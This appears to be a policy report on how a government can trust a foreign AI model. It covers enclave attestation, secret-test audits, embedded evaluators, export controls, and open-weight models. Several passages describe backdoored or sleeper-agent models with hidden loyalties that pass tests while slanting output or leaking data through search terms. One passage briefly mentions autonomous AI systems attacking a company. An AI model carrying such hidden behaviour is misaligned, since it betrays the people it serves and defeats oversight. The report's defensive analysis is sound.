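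The ministry concludes from reading the code, not from the attestation report, that the software leaves the draft alone. That conclusion holds only if the measurement covers everything that affects how the code behaves. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. One of the 28 was that WhatsApp's system loaded some settings after taking the measurement, so a malicious insider could have changed what the system did without changing its hash. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has plenty of good engineers, so a ministry should probably assume that a first version of any such system has faults of this kind, and ask to see the audit.

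### What Apple, Google and Anthropic have built

A genuine attestation can still mislead a customer who sees only their own. A supplier could prepare a special version of its software for one ministry, give the ministry that version's hash as the expected value, and pass every check. Apple's own description, *Private Cloud Compute*, presents a service that uses a public log to address this risk. The service handles AI requests that need larger models than a phone can run. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version for researchers to examine, and to list each one in a log that it can add entries to but cannot remove them from without detection. According to Apple's text as reproduced by ComputerBase, the user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements match an entry in the log.

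The log stops a supplier that has been ordered to spy from giving one customer a version that nobody else can see. Customers' devices refuse to send anything to an unlisted version, and listing a version leaves lasting public evidence. Someone still has to inspect the listed versions, and a well-hidden flaw may escape everyone who does.

When Apple announced the system, it made the chips, wrote the software and ran the service. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) observed that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Other companies have been involved since June 2026. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes an extension of the service to Google's cloud, where it uses Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. Apple and Google also built open-source software for the host machines, which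 outsiders can inspect. Forging the evidence might now require several companies to cooperate, but they are all American, so this gives limited reassurance to a ministry worried about the US government.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. The service uses enclaves on AMD processors, linked to servers with Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Google does not call the TPU servers enclaves in the strict sense but says their hardened design offers comparable protection. The phone checks the first server, and the servers then check each other before passing data on. Relays run by other companies hide the user's network address, so an attacker inside Google could not easily pick out one person's requests. A ministry might want similar protection, since the timing of its questions can be revealing.

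Google also publishes the hashes of its server programs in a ledger before the programs handle any traffic. But it admits servers to the system by comparing their measurements with "internal reference values", and in that document it was still only planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. In the IETF's terms, Google was acting as both Verifier and Reference Value Provider, and as Endorser for its own security chips. It commissioned an outside review from NCC Group (2025), whose ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days examining the architecture, the encrypted channels and the hardened TPU platform, among other things. The review did not cover the AMD-based enclave platform. It was a serious review by industry standards, but a user who distrusts Google still has to rely on Google for the most important check, which is comparing the servers' measurements with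 the reference values.

Apple and Google designed these services for consumers' data. Anthropic's design is closer to the ministry's problem because it also aims to protect a closed model's weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* treats most of the serving software as untrusted, and engineers can change that software often without endangering any secrets. A small loader on a separate virtual machine is the only part of the model server that handles decrypted data. It passes the data to the AI chip and returns encrypted results. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires code review by several engineers. A key server releases keys to the loader once the loader's measurements match the expected values.

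Anthropic acknowledged gaps in the design and called the work early research. It said that, for the time being, it would rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. Another server, which receives customers' requests, also decrypts each prompt before passing it on. Whoever runs the key server decides which machines to trust. Anthropic says it is exploring ways for other parties to check the trusted code and run their own key servers. This may be the most important idea in the design for a foreign government, because a ministry that held the key to its own data could refuse any software it had not approved.

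### Tests inside an enclave

A government can also test a closed model inside an enclave, so that the supplier doesn't see the test questions and the government doesn't see the weights. If the government tests the model over the internet instead, the supplier sees the questions and can train the model to pass. If the supplier hands over the weights, it risks losing control of them.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that links such a test to later use of the model. The supplier loads the encrypted weights into an enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test, computes a single overall score, and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log. When somebody later uses the model, a second enclave compares the hash of the weights with the one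 in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed record of the model, the question, the answer and the audit score. A ministry that received a suspicious answer could therefore prove to a regulator which model had given it.

As an optional first step, an enclave can compress a large model and certify which original the smaller copy came from. Auditing the smaller copy takes less compute, but the result is only approximate evidence about the full model.

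The researchers built a prototype with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into an enclave on Amazon's cloud that had no GPU. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. It answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for an uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU. It generated 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on the GPU. A batch of 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. Using a processor instead of a GPU thus raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold, and NVIDIA's later measurements suggest that it can be far lower.

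A government body first tried something like this with a leading AI company in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a pilot by OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, with Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. The pilot used only public material. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. The enclave combined an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest proposing, reviewing and approving the code. The pilot showed that two wary organisations could complete the procedure, but not that they would trust it with valuable models or tests.

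In 2026, two organisations tested a closed Google model with secret questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the tests, and Trask, Messing and colleagues give the details. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on one H100 with an Intel processor in Google's cloud. AVERI, an American AI-auditing non-profit, used prompts that no model had ever processed, from the reserve of a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

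A public institute in one country thus tested a closed model from another without showing the supplier its questions, which is close to what a buying government would want. But the arrangement assumed that Google was fairly trustworthy. Google wanted to keep some of its serving code secret as well as the weights. Under the plan, Google could black out parts of the code, and software would confirm that the hidden parts called only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. Rewriting Gemini's code to fit the list proved too much work for the project, so the testers could not inspect or check all of it, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also could not reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues disclose all of this and promise to work on it. The set-up seems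 good enough for its purpose, which was to keep test questions out of training data. A ministry that thought Google might be acting under orders would need those gaps closed before relying on it.

NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a research agreement between OpenMined and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The announcement gives national security as one reason models or tests may have to stay confidential.

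### Proof of identity and proof of behaviour

Attestation shows which software and weights the machine has loaded, but it cannot show how those weights will behave. If the supplier trained a backdoor into the model before encrypting the weights, the hash of the loaded weights would still match the expected hash, because the supplier calculated the expected hash from the same file. The chip would sign the report, the key server would release the key, and the ministry's software would send the draft treaty, all without any error in the checks. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge the general problem when they write of verifying that a system is in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

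An attested test does not solve this problem. It gives the ministry excellent evidence that the score is genuine and belongs to this model. But the score only measures how the model answers the test's questions, and a sleeper agent by definition answers those well.

Enclaves therefore help much more against some orders from the supplier's home government than against others. If officials demand the ministry's past prompts, the supplier has no readable copies to give them. If they demand a new version of the serving software that copies prompts, the hash changes and the ministry's computers stop sending prompts, provided that the ministry approves each version itself rather than accepting whatever the supplier lists. An order to plant something in the weights before the first delivery would succeed, and attestation would not detect it. An order to cut off the ministry's access would also succeed,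 because whoever hosts an enclave can always shut it down.

A backdoored model has fewer ways to do harm inside an enclave. The enclave's software can restrict outgoing traffic to the encrypted reply, so the model cannot post the draft treaty to a website. As with an air gap, though, the model can still slant the summary or write flawed code. The protection against leaks is also weaker if the ministry lets the model search the web, because the model could put confidential text in its search terms.

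If inspectors have examined a file of model weights and recorded its hash, the ministry can use an attestation report containing that hash to confirm that their conclusions apply to the model it is using. Without such an inspection, the ministry can confirm only that the model has not changed from day to day.

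## Letting outside inspectors examine the model

An inspector can study a model's weights without taking a copy. The supplier can let the inspector experiment on the real model using a computer in the supplier's offices. Researchers call this structured access. Supporters think a buyer could learn most of what it would from holding the weights, without the supplier having to give them to a foreign government.

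The best argument for inspections is that planting a backdoor can leave traces in the supplier's records and in people's memories. Somebody has to prepare the training data, book time on the chips, run the training and deal with colleagues who ask what it is for. A government that receives only the finished model has no access to those records or people. An inspector inside the company can compare the training logs with the data, ask an engineer why a run took longer than planned, and notice when two accounts don't match. An inspector who could read the serving software and its settings could also have found the hidden safeguards in Fable 5.

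Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, that evaluators working inside a company can examine its models more deeply and flexibly than those testing through an external interface, and under stronger security controls. They want evaluators to have the same access as company staff doing similar work. That would matter a lot to a suspicious buyer, because the company would find it hard to mislead evaluators who see what its staff see.

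Testing only the finished model also comes too late for some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo was becoming an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the example seems fair.

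Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential acquirers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms.

### What inspectors can see

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, divides access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can query the model, read its answers and see basic documentation. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and may be able to train it further on their own data. White-box access includes the weights, the training data, internal documents and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while it handles a particular input. Brundage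 and colleagues' scheme also includes interviews with staff, which this one leaves out.

A buying government could use each kind of access to check something different.

| What the inspector gets | What they can check | What may still escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the model answers the questions they think of | Behaviour behind a trigger nobody tried |
| Queries with the filters off, plus the model's raw reasoning and word probabilities | What the model does without safeguards around it, and whether its reasoning mentions aims that its answers leave out | Aims the model never writes down |
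| Activations | Whether certain names or subjects change the model's internal activity in ways its answers do not show | Activity whose meaning nobody understands |
| Weights | How this version differs from earlier ones, and how the model behaves after deliberate changes | Hidden behaviour that survives those changes |
| Training data and logs | Whether the data contain suspicious examples, and whether the recorded runs account for the finished model | Anything the supplier kept out of the records |
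| System prompts, filters and serving software | Whether the supplier alters or copies prompts, or treats some customers differently | Changes after the inspection |
| Staff interviews | Who could have changed what, and whether their accounts match the records | What staff do not know or will not tell |

A ministry worried mainly about leaks would learn more from the serving software than from the weights. Deeper access matters more for finding backdoors. In published experiments, auditors with access to the weights or training data have sometimes found planted behaviour that auditors limited to queries missed. Hurel and colleagues also cite Casper and others, who argue that black-box testers can misjudge why a model behaved as it did because they know so little about its design.

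RUSI's scheme separates permission to read a model's internals from permission to change them. Inspectors who can change the model can test it much more thoroughly, but they could also tamper with it, so a supplier has reason to allow changes only on a separate copy.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much confidence to place in it.

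- **AAL-1, limited assurance.** Auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system. They query several versions of it, with the safety filters on and off. For what happened in training they rely largely on the company's written statements.
- **AAL-2, moderate assurance.** The work takes at least several months and covers the company's practices as well as its systems. Auditors get grey-box access, samples of the training logs, parts of the training data and records of how the company divides up its computing power. They interview staff in several departments and rerun some of the company's own tests.
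- **AAL-3, high assurance.** A lead auditor stays for years, with white-box access and authority to examine any area of concern.
- **AAL-4, very high assurance.** Auditors verify the company's conduct continuously, using methods designed to catch active deception. Brundage and colleagues call the result "treaty-grade" confirmation.

At the lower two levels, auditors may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. A government worried about fraud by its supplier therefore needs one of the upper two levels, which Brundage and colleagues considered out of reach in January 2026. The embedded evaluations that began that autumn have some features of AAL-2, including conversations with staff and access to training records, but they were not designed to catch a company that is lying.

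A sound audit can also cover the wrong version of a model or the wrong risks. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may keep many versions of a model, including ones adjusted for particular customers and weights it has sent to a customer's own data centre. An audit of the standard version is therefore weak evidence about one made for a single ministry. They recommend auditing the company as a whole and list four kinds of risk to cover: deliberate misuse of AI, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social harms such as addiction. None of these clearly covers a supplier that plants a backdoor in its own product.

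### What the supplier risks

Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks in giving evaluators access to a model, drawing on three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all, some from AI companies. An outsider might steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it or get around its safeguards. Information might leak by accident, somebody might steal an evaluator's login, and access might continue after it should have ended. The report matches these risks to six kinds of access and proposes precautions, such as giving evaluators only the access a test requires, for a limited time.

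Attackers can steal an evaluator's login. In March 2026 they stole a key that gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to public models, and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information but treats both incidents as near-misses. Having evaluators work on the supplier's premises and equipment should reduce this risk, since less of the supplier's information would sit on the evaluators' own systems.

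RUSI's report has two limits for a buying government: Google supported the project, and the report covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. It also lists state-sponsored actors among the threats, and an American supplier may see a foreign ministry's inspector as similar to them, even if the ministry's reasons are honest. The supplier's home government may object as well. The United States barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, and would presumably be even less willing to let them study the weights.

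### Inspectors at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR has begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic, which chose METR, says evaluators need expertise and independence and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team of six has company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

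Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information, and it soon did so for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

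METR had less trouble with redactions in a pilot earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is plausible, and METR was open about them. But that report is missing much of the evidence for its conclusion, so a foreign government reading it has to decide how far to trust METR.

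### Inspectors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI chose them and agreed a separate scope with each. OpenAI says assessors may see material such as model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

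Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

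Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A complete version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

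OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

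The restriction on conversations may be the most damaging term for an inspector looking for backdoors, because an engineer who has noticed something odd is unlikely to report it if the company will hear about the conversation first. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, so readers at least know that something is missing.

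### Government institutes

Britain and the United States have public bodies that test AI models. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says it worked with both institutes and with private evaluators, and gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the release candidates. OpenAI reports their findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant", so it decides which findings to include. The institutes are public bodies with their own staff, but under a voluntary agreement the company can decline to take part or limit what it offers.

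At least one foreign government, Britain's, has already obtained access to unreleased American models through its institute. Singapore's institute also took part in the double-blind tests of Google's model. Both cases show that suppliers will let a friendly state run tests. A foreign state would need far more access to study weights and training records in search of a backdoor, and no supplier of a leading closed model appears to have announced an arrangement that grants it. Britain once had something closer for telecoms equipment, when a dedicated centre examined the source code of the Chinese company Huawei.

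### Disloyal to whom?

None of the embedded programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI has the stated aim of finding a backdoor that the supplier planted. OpenAI describes Apollo's task as assessing whether models could covertly work "against their developers' intentions". A buying government worries instead that the model covertly carries out those intentions. A model with a secret loyalty to its supplier could pass Apollo's assessment.

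Some of the work might still turn up a backdoor by accident. An assessor who reads training data for another purpose may notice examples that have no innocent explanation, and one who reads a model's raw reasoning may find unexplained mentions of a government. Charnock and colleagues recommend that every programme cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. Evaluators could extend the alignment work to cover secret loyalties, but they would have to ask whose intentions the model should follow.

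Since 2025, CAISI has been responsible for assessing the risks of adversaries' AI systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" (quoted in Hurel et al.). The US government evidently considers the threat serious enough to investigate when it could be the victim. But a foreign government buying an American model can hardly expect CAISI to check that model for backdoors on its behalf.

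### Whom a buying government could rely on

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would generally treat them as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

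Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's new terms, and METR's willingness to publicise the redactions in November counts in its favour. The objection about authority still seems right, because a company can presumably stop inviting an evaluator in, whereas a bank cannot refuse its regulator.

Inspectors may also depend on the company for money. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Transluce avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose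 their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also recommend standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

These measures would make an evaluator more independent of the company but not of its home government, which may be the bigger problem for a foreign buyer. If an American evaluator found a backdoor that served American intelligence, it might keep quiet even if it was honest about everything else, either because of a legal order or because its staff decided that publishing would harm their country. A government institute would be in a still more awkward position. The US government already has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw it has found or keep it for its own operations, and it would be tempted to keep a flaw in a model that foreign ministries use.

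A buying government could send its own experts, who would not have this divided loyalty. But the supplier would worry about espionage, with some justification, and many governments have few people who could make sense of the weights. Both sides might more easily accept an evaluator from a neutral country, if it had the skills and the supplier's home government could not pressure it. The British institute could do this for some buyers, but a government outside Britain's alliances may trust the institute little more than it trusts the US government.

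A jointly appointed team is probably the most promising of these options. The supplier would have a say in who entered the building, and the buying government would have at least one inspector who answered to it and could refuse to sign a misleading report. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to form consortia when no single organisation has all the necessary expertise, and a consortium could include people from more than one country. In the closest published example, an American nonprofit and Singapore's institute tested Google's model. Arms inspectors from rival states have worked under comparable constraints, known as managed access.

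The members would need to see the same evidence, because a buyer's inspector who receives only the redacted version learns little more than the public. They should also be able to repeat each other's tests, so that a ministry could check at least part of a report without relying on its author's judgment. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

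The supplier still has to agree to these inspections. Governments can put some pressure on it, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with especially strong ones for defence and health. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internal components where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means. A large buyer could insist on its own definition, but a supplier may choose to lose a small buyer's business rather than accept one.

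## Buying only open-weight or domestic models

All the arrangements described so far need the supplier's cooperation, and sceptics argue that a government that fears its supplier should not rely on that cooperation. For sensitive work, they would have the government buy only models whose weights it can download, or whose maker is subject to the country's own courts.

With an open-weight model, the ministry's engineers hold the file of weights. They compute its hash themselves, choose the serving software and decide when to change versions. They can test the model for as long as they like without the supplier seeing the questions. Everyone else downloads the same file, so a developer who wanted to target one ministry would have to put the backdoor where any researcher might find it. Nobody can take back a copy the ministry has downloaded.

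A government that buys a closed model from a domestic supplier has legal power over that supplier, which it would lack over a foreign one. It can order the supplier to open its training records, question its staff under oath and prosecute anyone who planted a backdoor.

Sceptics can object to foreign suppliers without thinking them dishonest, because even an honest company has to obey its own government. In June 2026, one company obeyed within hours.

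### The export directive of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company. He told Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence from his department, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

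Lawyers call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. It privately tells one company that it needs an export licence beyond those the general rules require. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

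The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised that using software remotely, without receiving any code, was not an export. According to Mayer Brown, there was also no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner in the world. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

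The order applied only to foreigners, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was complying.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global,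 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, notes that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change". The letter includes no criteria for doing so, no right of appeal and no direct protection for customers.

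### How allied governments reacted

The European Commission's spokesman said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency had lost access, and the EU had to negotiate with the White House to get it back (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). At the G7 summit that week, President Macron called the American decision "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI (Newsday, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody but said countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026).

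Leaders at the summit also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to diplomats quoted in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). That would have helped the chosen partners, but Washington would still have decided which countries qualified.

A calmer guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), argued that Europe was not much worse off in the short run, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and open models only months behind could do most of the same work, and because European administrations had not yet built American models deeply into their operations. It also correctly predicted that access would return, though a ministry that relied on Fable 5 would still have gone without it for 18 days.

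The directive showed that customers can lose access to a foreign model overnight, but it proved nothing about backdoors. The US government cut off access openly, Anthropic announced the order the same day, and none of these accounts suggests that officials altered the weights or asked for customers' data. A state that wanted to spy on foreigners through a model would presumably want them to keep using it. The episode suggests that an American company will quickly obey a government order it thinks mistaken, so it is important to know what else a government can order.

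### What the law lets a home government demand

The US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, during a court dispute over whether an American warrant covered emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Under the Act, a provider of communications or remote computing services has to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data are stored. Keeping data in a German data centre therefore does not protect them from an American warrant if an American company controls them.

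Officials using the Act still need a warrant, court order or subpoena under existing law. To read the contents of messages, they generally have to convince a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. The provider can challenge an order about a foreign customer if complying would risk breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. But a court can forbid the provider to tell the customer about the order.

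A foreign ministry probably has more to fear from American intelligence agencies than from American prosecutors. Intelligence gathering falls under other laws, chiefly the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and the court that oversees it works largely in secret.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret anything they know about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Neither article requires a court order or limits the help to data a company already holds. Defenders of the law point to "in accordance with the law" and to Article 8, which requires the agencies to respect human rights. The wording leaves it unclear whether an agency could demand a backdoor, and a foreign customer will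 probably never see a Chinese court rule on the question.

The CLOUD Act covers the disclosure of data and does not require a supplier to change a model. It applies only to data that the supplier has or controls, so a ministry can largely keep its data outside the Act by running the model on its own machines or by holding the only encryption key. The duty to assist under China's law could plausibly extend to changing the model itself. This risk applies even to an open-weight model, because the government could request changes before the developer releases the weights.

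### Open weights can still hide a backdoor

Downloading a model prevents its developer from seeing the prompts, but the developer could already have trained a backdoor into it. Researchers have built scanners that search open weights for hidden behaviour, but no scanner can prove that a model has none.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a European government that gives up closed American models because it fears the US government may end up with a model whose developer answers to the Chinese government. Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that EU agencies are evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure, and stresses that a model on local machines still needs testing, access controls and oversight.

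The US Congress has examined the same risk to American companies. In November 2026, after seven months of work, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that these models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They also want the United States to build its own alternative, which gives them a reason to stress the dangers, and their warning is not evidence that anyone has planted anything in the models. But the warning is sound, and it applies equally to a foreign ministry testing an American model.

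The report also describes how a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. This undermines one of the best arguments for open weights, outside scrutiny, because researchers around the world may have studied the original file, but perhaps nobody outside the contractor has studied the adapted version that a ministry receives. A ministry that wants the benefit of that scrutiny should download the original, check its hash and make any changes itself.

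Open weights protect availability better, though not completely. A government can keep using the version it has for as long as it has machines to run it, but it can't count on getting the next one. The committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

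### Domestic models may be weaker, or less domestic than they look

Few countries have a domestic model that matches the best American ones. Nolan (2026) writes in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that France's Mistral lags its American counterparts and that Europe otherwise has no company at the frontier. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *Who pulls the plug?* that no model available domestically in Britain competes with Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and that the gap will not close quickly.

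People disagree about how much it would cost to catch up, partly because they have different targets in mind. In a House of Lords debate published as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, said the institute could lead a team to train a British sovereign model "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". AI Frontiers notes that Meta will invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still trails OpenAI and Anthropic. Both could be right, since a few million pounds might pay for a useful model for summarising documents but would not pay for a rival to Mythos 5.

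The weaker performance of open-weight or domestic models matters more for some jobs than others. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted by Nolan, doubts that a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race, and she is probably right about routine translation. Her argument is weakest for cyber defence. If attackers have a stronger model than the defenders, they may find flaws in the ministry's networks first, so refusing a foreign model to avoid a possible backdoor could leave the ministry more exposed to other attacks.

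A model sold as domestic may also depend on foreign models. A company may train foreign open weights further, or train its own model on a foreign model's outputs. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research which found that country-of-origin labels can hide the models a product builds on, along with behaviour and security risks it inherits from them. Before relying on a domestic model, a government should therefore ask the developer for a full list of the models used to make it. The government has the legal power to insist on an answer, which is an advantage over buying abroad.

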